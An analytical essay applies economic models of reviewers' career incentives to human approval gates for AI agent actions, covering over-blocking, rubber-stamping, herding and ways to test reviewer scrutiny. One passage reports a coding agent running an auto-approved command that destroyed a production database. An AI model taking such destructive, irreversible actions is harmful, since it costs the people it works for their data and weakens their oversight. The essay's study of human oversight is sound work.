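# How reviewers' career incentives affect human approval of AI agent actions

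## What a reviewer decides and how the decision affects a career

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands, editing files and changing database records, as well as to write. Many organisations let an agent take certain actions only after a person, the reviewer, agrees. The point at which the agent must stop and wait for an answer is an approval gate. Reviewers are often employees, and a manager, a client or the wider job market judges how good they are at the job. Whoever makes that judgement is the evaluator. A reviewer who expects the evaluator to look at a decision has to think about how it will appear as well as about the action itself, and the two considerations can conflict. The reviewer might then approve actions they doubt, block actions they believe in, or overrule the AI mainly to show that they can.

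### A request to delete some orders

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, describes a typical case. A user asks an agent to archive old orders and then delete them. The agent reads the orders table straight away because the developer has marked reading as safe. It then proposes to write a file, `orders_archive.csv`, and run `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01'`. The software pauses both actions and shows the reviewer each tool's name, its exact arguments and a one-line description. Another example on the page labels such requests "SQL execution requires DBA approval", where DBA stands for database administrator.

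The reviewer can approve or reject the deletion. For the file operation, they can also edit the tool's arguments or reply in its place. When they reject an action, they can send the agent a reason, such as "Archive the rows before deleting them."

The prompt does not show how many orders the command would remove or whether the archive is complete. In the example, the archive file holds one order, but the stand-in delete function reports 42 deleted rows. The mismatch is surely accidental, since this is sample data, but reviewers are there to catch this kind of problem, and they would need a query that the prompt doesn't include.

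Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services, asks operations engineers a similar question. In Microsoft's example, the agent reports that a production app is slow, proposes restarting it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows two buttons, Approve and Deny.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes automatic rules that screen actions before a human reviewer sees them. Some rules refuse dangerous actions, others let low-risk actions through, and the reviewer decides on the rest. How often a harmful action reaches the reviewer therefore depends on both the rules and the agent.

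### When approving is worth it

A decision at the gate has four possible results.

| | The action is sound | The action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Right approval: the organisation gains G | Wrongful approval: it loses L |
| **Reviewer blocks** | Wrongful block: it forgoes G | Right block: it avoids L |

Let p be the probability, given everything the reviewer knows, that the action is sound. Count a block as zero, since nothing happens. Approving then brings pG − (1 − p)L on average, and it is at least as good as blocking when pG ≥ (1 − p)L. Rearranged, the efficient rule is to approve when

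p ≥ L / (G + L).

Suppose the deletion saves one hour of work if it is sound and requires 99 hours of reconstruction if it is not. The reviewer should then approve it only when at least 99% sure that it is sound. At 95%, approving would lose four hours on average, even though the deletion is very probably sound. If a needless restart wastes about as much time as a useful one saves, the threshold for approving a restart is about 50%.

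The rule treats a block as final. If the agent can come back an hour later with a better command, a wrongful block only delays the work, so G should be the value of avoiding that delay. A smaller G raises the threshold, so the rule favors more caution.

Reviewers can depart from the rule in either direction. Rubber-stamping means approving an action regardless of one's own judgment of it. Reflexive blocking means blocking an action that is worth approving given what the reviewer knows. Neither is easy to identify from a raw approval rate. For example, suppose 999 in every 1,000 deletions that reach the reviewer are sound. Compared with perfect checking, approving all of them unread loses an average of 0.001 × 99 hours per request, or about six minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, rubber-stamping is the efficient policy.

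### What the evaluator infers

The economic theory of career concerns starts from Eugene Fama's 1980 argument that managers will often work properly without performance contracts, because employers in the labour market observe their results and pay them accordingly. Bengt Holmstrom modelled this argument in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a 1982 paper that appeared in a journal in 1999. In the model, a manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck, but employers observe only the total. Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's talent for certain, and each period's wage equals the output that employers expect. The manager receives no bonus, but a good result today raises the estimate of their talent and therefore tomorrow's wage.

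So the manager works harder than the current wage alone would justify. Employers expect this and subtract the expected effort when they judge talent, so the extra work doesn't raise their estimate. The manager still has to do it, because slacking would look like a lack of ability. The pressure fades as the record grows, because each new result changes the estimate less. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics and left the results qualitatively the same.

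A reviewer, though, mostly judges proposals and produces little output of their own. The second half of *Managerial Incentive Problems* considers a manager whose position is closer to a reviewer's, because the manager chooses investments. Talented managers' investments succeed more often, so the outcome of each investment is evidence of the manager's talent. The firm cares about how much money a project makes or loses, while the manager cares about what its success or failure would reveal about their talent.

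The inference is easy to work through for an approval gate. Suppose skilled reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions and unskilled reviewers catch 20%, and half of all reviewers are skilled. A reviewer's reputation is the evaluator's current estimate of the probability that this reviewer is skilled, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. One harmful action slips through. A skilled reviewer lets that happen with probability 0.2 and an unskilled one with probability 0.8, so by Bayes' rule the new reputation is

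(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

A second slip would lower it to about 0.06. For a veteran who starts at 0.95, one slip lowers it only to about 0.83, which illustrates Holmstrom's point about long records.

The size of the damage does not enter this calculation directly. If two mistakes were equally hard to spot, one that wastes 99 hours reflects as badly on the reviewer's skill as one that wastes two. Size still matters indirectly, because the evaluator is more likely to hear about a large loss. The organisation and the reviewer can therefore have different stakes in a decision even when both want harmful actions stopped.

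Career concerns alone don't make reviewers timid. If the evaluator also hears about every harmful action the reviewer catches, a catch raises the evaluator's estimate of a newcomer from 0.5 to 0.8, and a miss lowers it to 0.2. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, so the expected estimate stays at 0.5. Holmstrom's manager faces the same balance and, if indifferent to risk, has no reason to prefer one project over another. Something else has to tilt the decision, which may be dislike of risk, something the reviewer knows and the evaluator doesn't, or the fact that people usually don't see what a blocked action would have done.

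Career incentives can raise or lower the confidence a reviewer needs before approving an action. If a reviewer cares about both the organisation's hours and their own prospects, and weighs the career harm they expect from a wrongful approval as equal to eight more lost hours, their threshold for the restart (G = L = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the evaluator instead resents blocks, and the reviewer weighs the harm from each block as equal to 20 lost hours, their threshold for the deletion falls from 99% to 79%. These penalties are invented, and real ones depend on what the evaluator sees and how they interpret it.

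### Employees and developers working alone

None of this applies unless an evaluator can connect decisions with results. Organisations that deploy agents have the tools to do so. In an example workflow from Microsoft, a junior engineer asks Azure SRE Agent to repair a broken connection setting. The engineer's role does not allow approval, so the agent sends its plan to an administrator, who reviews and approves it. Auditors can hold a third role that lets them read the agent's conversations and incident records. The system also logs each approval or rejection, and Microsoft supplies a query that lists the past month's decisions. The same log holds the severity and outcome of incidents, so a manager could start there to compare approvals with the outages that followed.

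A searchable log doesn't prove that managers use it to decide promotions, and nobody appears to have measured career incentives among people who approve agent actions. Holmstrom's theory applies to these reviewers only by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on how closely their actual evaluator resembles the market in his theory, which watches workers' performance.

The situation is different for a developer approving actions on their own project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a proposed command and prompts the developer for approval. The developer can approve it, approve it and turn off prompts for that kind of command, or reject it. Some prompts also include an option to have an automatic classifier make later decisions. A developer working alone can require fewer approvals whenever the prompts become annoying, and has to deal with any problems that result.

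*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which Alexey Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code ran a command in February 2026 that destroyed the infrastructure behind his course platform, including a database with two and a half years of student work. The command was approved automatically, so there was strictly no approval gate, but Grigorev had seen the agent announce the step and let it go ahead because it "looked logical". Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later. Grigorev paid for the faster support, called the incident his own fault, and now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. His mistake can be explained without reference to reputation, since he stood to gain the saved time and bore the loss, which made his interests nearly identical to the project's.

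The engineer comes close to having no evaluator, but he also teaches and writes for other engineers, and Fortune (2026) retold the story to a much larger audience. Clients evaluate freelancers, as users do the maintainers of public code. The theory applies mainly to employees because their evaluator is nearby and controls their pay, but few people who work in public have no evaluator.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that the person who oversees an agent should not also benefit from the output under review, because someone who benefits has a reason to approve it. Separating these roles seems right, but a reviewer who gains nothing from a sound action may have little left at stake except the evaluator's opinion.

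### Other causes of the same behaviour

Microsoft advises teams to watch what the agent recommends for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. This works if reviewers approved the recommendations because they judged them sound, but the team learns little about the agent if reviewers were tired or didn't want to be the engineer who holds everything up. At least four causes other than career concerns can produce the same run of approvals, and some can also produce excessive blocking.

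Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a central weakness of current agent oversight. Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI was wrong, which automation bias can explain even if they had no worries about their employer.

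Checking also takes time that the reviewer may need for other work, and targets can make reviewers less willing to spend it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, officials were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many passed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices issued. Such targets can lead to rubber-stamping even if no superior judges the reviewers' skill.

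Fear of legal liability is fear of a lawsuit or a formal penalty. It overlaps with career concerns, since the same harmful approval can bring both. But a court considers whether the reviewer broke a duty, while a future employer considers whether the reviewer is competent. Both concerns can also be mixed with a general fear of getting into trouble. When Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers between 2014 and 2019, staff were allowed to override its recommendations, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. That looks like a career concern one level above the reviewer, though the European Union's account does not establish whether the managers feared for their reputations or feared something more formal.

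A log of decisions isn't enough to tell the causes apart. It helps to ask reviewers in confidence, before they decide, how likely the action is to be sound. A reviewer with automation bias will give a high probability and approve, so the error is in the belief. A tired or hurried reviewer will give a probability that barely changes with the details of the request. A reviewer with career concerns may say 90%, which is too low to justify the deletion, and approve it anyway. Liability can also lead reviewers to decide against their own estimate, usually by blocking an action they believe is sound enough to approve.

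To go further, somebody has to change one condition and hold the rest fixed.

| Cause | Change that should alter the decisions |
|---|---|
| Career concerns | Show the decisions to the evaluator, or stop showing them |
| Approval fatigue | Send fewer requests, or give the reviewer a break |
| Automation bias | Present the same command as a colleague's proposal |
| Cost of effort | Make the check quicker, or set aside paid time for it |
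| Legal liability | Protect the reviewer from legal claims while the evaluator sees as much as before |

Reviewers who know they are being watched may simply try harder, so changes in their decisions need careful interpretation. If they take longer and make both fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections, career concerns are encouraging careful work, as Fama hoped. The change is worrying if they make fewer mistakes of one kind but the added harm from the other kind outweighs the benefit.

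Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning signs that are easier to monitor, such as review times that shrink while approval rates hold steady, or a disagreement rate that falls over several months. Either could result from fatigue, or from a reviewer correctly learning that the agent is reliable. A planted test action, which is a proposal known in advance to be harmful and never executed, removes that ambiguity because there is no good reason to approve it. Approval shows that scrutiny failed, but not why. Comparing reviewers who know their evaluator will see the score with reviewers who know it will stay private could show whether career concerns contributed. Keeping scores private may be hard, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse such monitoring data in performance reviews. If reviewers suspect this, the test itself gives them a career concern.

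## Models that predict too much blocking

If a database administrator approves a request to delete old orders and the command removes records that customers still need, the administrator's name is in the log. If the administrator blocks a sound request, the organisation loses an hour of work, but nobody discovers the mistake because the command never runs. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) describes the same imbalance among investment officers and engineers who certify untried technology. A recommendation that fails creates "an observable record with a name attached to it", but the organisation never observes what it lost when an adviser declined to recommend a good project.

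This asymmetry alone doesn't cause excessive blocking, because approved actions can also succeed in public and, as with Holmstrom's manager, the expected gains and losses in reputation balance. For reviewers to block too much, they must also dislike risking their reputation, or know something that makes them expect approval to hurt it on average.

### Early models of cautious managers

*Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa, 1986) attributes managers' excessive caution to dislike of risk. In its model, as summarised in Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992), everyone, including the manager, learns about the manager's ability from the firm's projects, as in Holmstrom's earlier model. The manager can drop a project, or report its prospects truthfully to a superior and ask for approval. If the firm always pays the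 manager's estimated worth, the manager drops too many projects, because any of them could reveal low ability.

Suppose that approving an agent's action will move a newcomer's reputation from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and that the newcomer values reputation at its square root, so each further gain is worth less than the one before. Approving is then worth (√0.8 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.67, and blocking is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so the newcomer blocks. The newcomer would accept any certain reputation above 0.45 to avoid the gamble.

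The best contract in Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa's model insures the manager with a wage that can rise after good news but doesn't fall after bad news. The manager then wants to try too many projects, so the firm often has to ration capital. A reviewer whose pay could only rise might likewise approve too freely, and the organisation would need a separate limit on risky actions.

Caution can also benefit people other than the manager. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) showed in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt* that managers who want to build a reputation favour relatively safe projects. This suits the firm's lenders, who lose money if a gamble fails and gain nothing extra if it pays off. Shareholders are tempted to gamble because lenders bear part of the loss. The managers' caution offsets this temptation and can even leave shareholders better off. Something similar could happen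 when an agent works for one team in a database that several teams share. That team gains if the command works, but the others bear much of the damage if it doesn't, so a reviewer who seems too strict to the team may be about strict enough for the organisation.

*Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions* (Hirshleifer, 1993) adds another motive, the wish to bring good news forward and delay bad news. Blocking an action can help a reviewer delay bad news, because an action that never runs cannot fail this quarter.

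Rasmusen offered an explanation with no career concerns at all. In his model, a boss who is indifferent to risk compares the present policy, whose value is certain, with a new one, whose value a staff member has estimated with some error. The average new policy is worse than the present one, which the firm chose with care. When an estimate comes out well above that average, luck has probably helped, so the boss should mark it down. With normally distributed values and errors, the lowest estimate the boss should accept is

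y* = θ₀ + (σᵤ² / σₑ²)(θ₀ − θ̄),

where θ₀ is the value of the present policy, θ̄ is the average value of new policies, σᵤ² is the variance of the estimation errors and σₑ² is the variance of the new policies' true values. Suppose the present policy is worth 100, new ones average 90, and both standard deviations are 15. The boss should then reject any new policy with an estimate below 110. If the errors have a standard deviation of 40, the bar rises to 171.

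This boss maximises profit by turning down a policy with an estimated value of 105, though an outsider would see timidity. Similarly, a reviewer who blocks commands that look mildly useful, because such estimates have proved too high before, is acting on their own properly discounted information rather than by reflex. Rasmusen's correction disappears when the value of the status quo is equally uncertain, as it may be when an engineer decides whether to restart a slow app that could crash if left alone. The correction reverses when the average proposal is better than doing nothing. If new policies average 110, the formula lowers the bar to 90, so a reviewer of a generally reliable agent should sometimes approve an action that looks slightly worse than leaving things as they are.

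### The confidence needed to approve

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, calculate how confident an expert must be before recommending a risky option. Translated to an approval gate, events run in this order:

1. The proposed action is either sound or harmful, and nobody knows which.
2. The reviewer has a reputation, ρ, with the evaluator.
3. The reviewer examines private evidence, arrives at a probability p that the action is sound, and approves or blocks.
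4. A block always stands. An approval takes effect with probability λ, which is at least as high for reviewers of higher standing, because a client or committee may still refuse.
5. If the action runs, everyone sees whether it succeeds. If it doesn't run, nobody learns anything.
6. The evaluator updates the reputation. The reviewer receives a career value W, which rises with reputation, and a bonus b if the approved action succeeded.

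Let Δs be the change in career value after a success, which is positive, and Δf the change after a failure, which is negative. Compared with blocking, approving brings the reviewer an expected gain of

λ[p(Δs + b) + (1 − p)Δf].

The reviewer approves when this is at least zero, which means when p is at least

−Δf / (Δs + b − Δf).

For example, suppose that 90% of the actions that skilled reviewers approve turn out well, compared with 60% for unskilled reviewers, and that career value equals reputation. A newcomer whose reputation is 0.5 rises to 0.60 after a success (Δs = 0.10) and falls to 0.20 after a failure (Δf = −0.30). Without a bonus, the newcomer must be 0.30/0.40, or 75%, sure that an action will turn out well before approving it. A success bonus worth 0.20 would lower that threshold to 50%.

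The cutoff does not depend on the organisation's gain G or loss L, because the expert in the basic model cares only about reputation and the bonus. A 75% cutoff is therefore too strict for the restart, where the efficient threshold was 50%, and far too lax for the deletion, where it was 99%. The model predicts too much blocking only for actions whose possible damage is modest compared with their benefit. An extension gives the expert a share in the material result, which can make the expert more or less cautious.

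The probability λ also drops out of the cutoff, so a second approver would not change the first reviewer's standard. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in a working paper with the same title, find instead that stricter gatekeeping makes experts demand more evidence. The results differ because an expert whose risky recommendation goes no further receives nothing under the 2026 payoff formula, but keeps the value of an unchanged reputation under the 2025 one. The 2025 version seems closer to an approval gate, where a reviewer overruled by a second approver still has a job and a record.

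Lukyanov and Vlasova's main result concerns standing. They prove that reviewers with higher reputations demand stronger evidence if, at the cutoff p̄,

p̄Δs′ + (1 − p̄)Δf′ ≤ 0.

The primes denote the change in each quantity as reputation rises. The condition requires that the reward for success not grow fast enough to outweigh any growth in the penalty for failure. They explain the condition by saying that visible failures become especially damaging for respected experts, but it can also hold when the penalty for failure shrinks. In the example above, a veteran at 0.9 falls to 0.69 after a failure, a smaller drop than the newcomer's. But a success lifts the veteran only to 0.93, because there is little left to gain, so the required confidence rises to 87%.

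The condition can fail. If experts of high standing gain much more from success than juniors do, perhaps because only they are in line for promotion, they take more risks. An appendix derives the condition from normally distributed signals, but in its formulas an expert who starts with a higher reputation than another ends with a lower one after the same failure. Bayes' rule gives the opposite, so the condition is better treated as an assumption.

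If the model holds, senior reviewers should approve less often than juniors, and fewer of their approvals should go wrong. But seniors may also be more skilled or receive harder requests, so a convincing test would need something like randomly rotating reviewers. Loan officers suit such tests because bad loans leave a record, while refused loans usually don't.

### Why doubtful approvals cost reputation

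The newcomer's 75% bar equals the success rate that the evaluator expects from a newcomer's approvals, halfway between 90% and 60%. But a reviewer who approves every action with a chance of success above 75% will approve some at 80% and some at 95%, so the average will exceed 75%. Once the evaluator expects this higher average, a reviewer who approves an action at 75% no longer breaks even.

Lukyanov and Vlasova also assume that the safe choice leaves reputation unchanged. But an evaluator could learn about a reviewer's skill from a block if skilled reviewers blocked more or less often than unskilled ones.

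Lukyanov and colleagues address both points. In their model, half of all projects are good, and neither the adviser nor the market knows whether the adviser is skilled. The organisation has committed to carrying out any risky project the adviser recommends, much as an agent proceeds once its reviewer approves. The adviser has a small stake in the result, with gains and losses in the same proportion as the organisation's, and so would apply the efficient rule if reputation didn't matter.

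The adviser sees a signal x between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring the project. For a skilled adviser, the probability density of x is 1 + h(2x − 1) if the project is good and 1 − h(2x − 1) if it is bad. For an unskilled adviser, a smaller l replaces h, so the signal distinguishes good projects from bad ones less reliably. The adviser recommends the project when x is at least z. With h = 0.8, l = 0.2 and z = 0.5, reviewers at an approval gate would behave as follows.

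| | Skilled reviewer | Unskilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a sound action | 70% | 55% |
| Approves a harmful action | 30% | 45% |
| Blocks, across all actions | 50% | 50% |

Skilled reviewers block more of the harmful actions and fewer of the sound ones than unskilled reviewers do. Sound and harmful actions are equally common, so these differences cancel and both types block the same share, z, of the actions they review. An evaluator who sees only that a reviewer blocked an action therefore learns nothing about the reviewer's skill, and the reviewer's reputation stays at ρ.

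The result of an approval does carry information. Let a = ρh + (1 − ρ)l be the average sharpness of the signal. Reputation then becomes ρ(1 + hz)/(1 + az) after a success and ρ(1 − hz)/(1 − az) after a failure. For a newcomer with ρ = 0.5, a is also 0.5, which gives

- after a success, 0.5 × 1.4 / 1.25 = 0.56
- after a failure, 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.40

A reviewer whose signal falls exactly on the bar is 50% confident that the action is sound. Approving gives this reviewer an expected reputation of 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.48, while blocking keeps it at 0.50.

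The missing 0.02 arises because the reviewer knows how strong the signal was, while the evaluator knows only that it was above the bar. Approved actions succeed 62.5% of the time on average, which gives an expected reputation of 0.50, so approving is a fair bet from the evaluator's point of view. But a reviewer whose signal is right at the bar knows that this action is less likely to succeed than the average approved action. A reviewer with the strongest possible signal is 75% confident, expects a reputation of 0.52, and gains by approving.

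The reasoning does not assume that the person dislikes risk. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, traces it to an example in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and shows that it holds more generally, unless the person is strongly attracted to risk.

How much blocking this causes depends on what else the reviewer has at stake. Lukyanov and colleagues give a numerical illustration with equal gains and losses, so the efficient policy is to block 50% of projects. Their adviser personally gains or loses 0.4 with each project, on a scale where moving from a reputation as certainly unskilled to one as certainly skilled is worth 1. That adviser blocks 55%. If the personal stake is halved, the same equations give about 60%. With no personal stake, no intermediate standard is stable, because whatever standard the evaluator expects, an adviser with a project that just meets it prefers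 to block, and approvals stop. The alternative is for the adviser to approve everything, in which case the evaluator learns nothing about the adviser's judgement from the results.

In this model, a reviewer without a personal stake would refuse everything doubtful, which is a problem for Mitchell and colleagues' advice to keep reviewers from benefiting. Lukyanov and colleagues prefer to adjust the incentives directly, and find that protection after failure is cheaper than a bonus for success.

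The argument also holds only if some approvals are weaker than others. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, model an expert who can release or withhold a certificate that a project needs to proceed. All favourable assessments in the model are equally strong, so the weakest approval is also the average one. An expert who is indifferent to income risk therefore has no career reason to withhold a certificate, and only an expert who dislikes uncertain future income becomes cautious. A reviewer who relays a pass or fail from a security scanner resembles the expert in this model, while one who reads each command and finishes with varying degrees of doubt is closer to the adviser who loses 0.02.

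### What changes at an approval gate

None of these models includes data on people who approve agent actions, and several of their assumptions look doubtful in that setting. The most obviously doubtful one is that half of all projects are good. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge in *Endogenous Vindication* that when good and bad projects are not equally common, the frequency of favourable assessments generally depends on ability, so an evaluator can learn something about ability from a block alone.

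Suppose that of every 10,000 requested actions, 9,900 are sound and 100 are harmful. Skilled reviewers block 1% of the sound actions and 80% of the harmful ones, or 179 in total. If unskilled reviewers are nervous, they block 5% of the sound actions and 20% of the harmful ones, or 515 in total, and a single block lowers a newcomer's reputation from 0.50 to about 0.26. If unskilled reviewers are instead oblivious, they block only 1% of the sound actions and the same 20% of the harmful ones, or 119 in total, and a single block raises the newcomer's reputation from 0.50 to 0.60.

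The two cases create almost opposite incentives. When bad reviewers are nervous, a newcomer who cared only about reputation would approve an action they thought 19% likely to be sound. When bad reviewers are oblivious, the same newcomer would block an action they knew to be sound, because even a successful approval leaves their reputation at 0.50. Evaluators would eventually notice this and adjust, so the figures show only the direction of the initial incentive. Still, when almost every action is sound, the prediction of too much blocking depends heavily on what evaluators think bad reviewers are like.

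The agent's reliability may matter as well. In *Endogenous Vindication*, a client carries out the project that an expert has certified, and greater effort by the client makes success more likely. It also makes failure more damaging to the expert, because poor execution is no longer a good excuse. In some cases, making effort easier leads the expert to withhold certificates permanently, although every project would have been more productive. Competent agents could affect reviewers similarly. If a dependable agent faithfully executes a bad migration plan, the reviewer who approved it can't blame clumsy execution and is more likely to be suspected of poor judgment.

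Retries weaken the asymmetry because they can reveal whether a block was right. If the agent submits the same command a week later, another administrator approves it, and it works, the first administrator's block looks like a mistake. If the evaluator eventually learned the truth about every blocked action, the reviewers in the table would have a reputation of 0.40 after a wrongful block and 0.56 after a right one. The reviewer who is 50% confident would then expect a reputation of 0.48 from either decision, so the bias would disappear.

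Retries probably expose wrongful blocks more often than they confirm correct ones, since a sound command may run later but a dangerous one usually won't. If the evaluator lowers reputation to 0.40 for each exposed mistake and leaves it at 0.50 otherwise, that reviewer's expected reputation after blocking is only 0.45, and the bias favours approval. But an agent often returns with a better command, such as one that archives the rows before deleting them. If the revised command succeeds, that suggests the block was right.

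Reviewers may also check too much when no one sees how blocked actions would have turned out. In the model of *Managerial Career Concerns and Investments in Information* (2001), managers choose projects efficiently but spend too much on evaluating them when payoffs are visible only for accepted projects. Similarly, a reviewer of agent actions might run ten queries where two would do, which would look diligent in the log but delay the work.

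Complaints from the people who asked for an action can make a block costly even if nobody ever learns whether it was right. If approvals always take effect and there is no bonus, adding a cost k to every block changes Lukyanov and Vlasova's cutoff to

(−Δf − k) / (Δs − Δf).

For the newcomer who needed 75% confidence, a penalty of 0.10 for a complaint lowers the confidence required to 50%, and a penalty of 0.30 removes the requirement. A sensible evaluator would discount complaints, because requesters want their work done and will object to correct blocks too. Complaints also depend on someone waiting for the work. A product team will notice a blocked release within the hour, but perhaps nobody will miss a clean-up job that an agent proposed overnight, so excessive blocking is more likely for jobs of that kind.

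The prediction of too much blocking is most sensitive to what reviewers know about their own skill. In the models above where caution comes from reputation and projects of unknown quality, reviewers know no more about their skill than their evaluators do. Chen shows that if people privately know their ability, career concerns make them take too many risks. Talented people are more likely to succeed with a risky project, so choosing the safe one is "a sign of weakness". Under a natural condition on success rates, reputation is higher after a risky project that fails than after a safe choice. The result holds even for people who dislike risk.

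Chen thinks it is plausible that neither workers nor their employers know how able the workers are in organisations that monitor employees closely and evaluate them often. Workers are more likely to have private knowledge of their ability if they are self-employed or have enough experience to have learned how good they are. A closely monitored new employee who reviews agent actions would therefore tend to block too much, and a seasoned contractor might approve too much. Evidence would help only the new employee. In Chen's model, a manager who can prove how promising a project is reveals that proof and chooses efficiently if they don't know their own ability, but still takes too many risks if they do.

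The analogy is weak in one respect, because talent in Chen's model makes the risky project more likely to succeed, whereas a reviewer's skill helps them tell a safe deletion from a dangerous one without making either safer. Approval could still be a sign of skill when reviewers must be very confident that a deletion is safe before approving it, since only someone who can check the archive properly will ever be 99% sure. When the required confidence is low, a reviewer needs strong evidence to justify a block, so blocking may be the stronger sign of skill.

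## Models that predict too much approval

In the blocking models, the reviewer is the first to judge an action. But an agent requests approval only after its own analysis has supported the action, so a reviewer who blocks it contradicts an earlier verdict. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore good information of their own. This behaviour, called reputational herding, occurs because a mistake harms a person's reputation less when others make it too.

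### Why the second manager copies the first

*Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), works through a simple model in which two managers, a leader and a follower, decide in turn whether to invest in the same project. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and nobody knows which, including the manager. Each receives a private signal about the project, which is usually right if the manager is smart and no better than a coin toss if the manager is dumb.

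The important assumption is that two smart managers always receive the same signal, even when it is wrong. Part of any project's value is unpredictable, and bad luck misleads all competent observers in the same way. The follower sees the leader's decision before deciding. Afterwards everyone learns whether the project was good, and the market updates both managers' reputations. The managers care only about these reputations.

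Suppose half of all managers are smart and a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time. The average manager's signal is then right 65% of the time. A leader who acts on their signal ends with a reputation of 0.62 if right and 0.29 if wrong, or 0.50 on average. Acting against the signal would average 0.40. So the leader acts on their signal, and the follower can infer it from the decision.

Suppose the leader invests but the follower's signal is bad. The two signals are equally reliable and cancel out, so the follower thinks the project has a 50% chance of being good. If the market believes that followers act on their own signals, the follower's reputation will be as follows.

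| | Follower is right | Follower is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision as the leader** | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| **Opposite decision** | 0.53 | 0.13 |

A shared mistake lowers the follower's reputation by 0.04, and a lone mistake lowers it by 0.37. Two smart managers who are wrong are always wrong together, while two dumb managers make the same mistake only by coincidence, so a shared mistake looks more like bad luck. Opposite signals show that at least one manager is dumb, and the one who was wrong is more likely to be the dumb one.

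With even odds on the project, the follower's expected reputation is 0.33 from acting on the bad signal and 0.56 from copying the leader, so the follower invests. Once the market realises that followers copy, it learns nothing from their decisions, and a follower who copies stays at 0.50. That is still better than the 0.33 for revealing a contrary signal, so the follower keeps copying and the information in the signal is wasted. Likewise, when the leader declines to invest, a follower with a good signal declines too.

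### Whether skilled people must make the same mistakes

If smart managers' errors were uncorrelated, the follower's reputation would be 0.62 after a correct decision and 0.29 after a mistake, whatever the leader did. A follower who thought the project 50% likely to be good would expect a reputation of 0.45 from either choice and have no reason to copy the leader. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires smart managers' errors to be correlated.

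In a 2000 comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this conclusion depends on Scharfstein and Stein's special assumption that a signal by itself reveals nothing about the ability of the manager who receives it. In the simple version above, that assumption holds only if good projects are exactly as common as bad ones.

Suppose instead that 60% of projects are good and that errors are unrelated. If the leader invests and the follower's signal is bad, the two signals cancel and the follower again sees a 60% chance that the project is good. Investing now brings an expected reputation of 0.48 and refusing brings 0.42, so the follower copies the leader. If the leader refuses and the follower's signal is good, the chance is again 60%, but this time the follower invests, contradicting the leader, so followers copy only the decision that the odds already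 favoured.

Copying in this case can be harmless. A follower who approves a restart at 60% confidence, when the threshold is 50%, makes the right decision for a selfish reason. Approving the deletion of old orders at the same confidence would be wrong, because that requires 99%.

Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in a reply to the comment, used a stricter definition of herding, under which the second person "always ignores his own information and follows agent 1". The 60% example doesn't meet this definition because the follower copies investments but not refusals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, gave an example that does. Two experts receive unrelated signals of varying strength about a question with even odds. A favourable report from the first expert raises the probability to 62.5%, an unfavourable one lowers it to 37.5%, and the second expert repeats either report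 regardless of their own signal. Herding can therefore occur without correlated errors, although they make it stronger.

### When approval is the expected answer

*Professional advice* also considers a single expert who reports to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the truth and judges the expert by how well the report matches it. If one answer is already likely, the expert can improve the chance of a match by leaning further towards it than the evidence justifies. The evaluator expects this and discounts the report.

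In this model, the expert can communicate at most the direction of their evidence, not its strength. Once the evaluator thinks one answer is more than two-thirds likely, the expert can't communicate anything, however good their reputation. For an expert of middling reputation, that threshold is 50.7%.

At an approval gate where nearly every action is sound, approval is the likely answer. Suppose reviewers have the same skills as the managers above and 99% of requests are sound. If a reviewer sees a warning sign in a deletion request, the probability that the deletion is sound falls only from 99% to 98.2%, because an average reviewer's signal is right 65% of the time. Under the efficient rule, the reviewer should block the deletion, because deletions require a 99% probability of being sound. But if the evaluator takes decisions at face value, the reviewer's expected reputation is 0.61 after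 approving and 0.29 after blocking.

Reviewers who block an action are also at a disadvantage because nobody sees what it would have done. In this example, skilled reviewers see a warning sign in 21% of requests and unskilled reviewers in 50%, so blocking alone gives the evaluator reason to think a reviewer is unskilled. If unskilled reviewers instead tended to miss warning signs, blocking would suggest that a reviewer is skilled.

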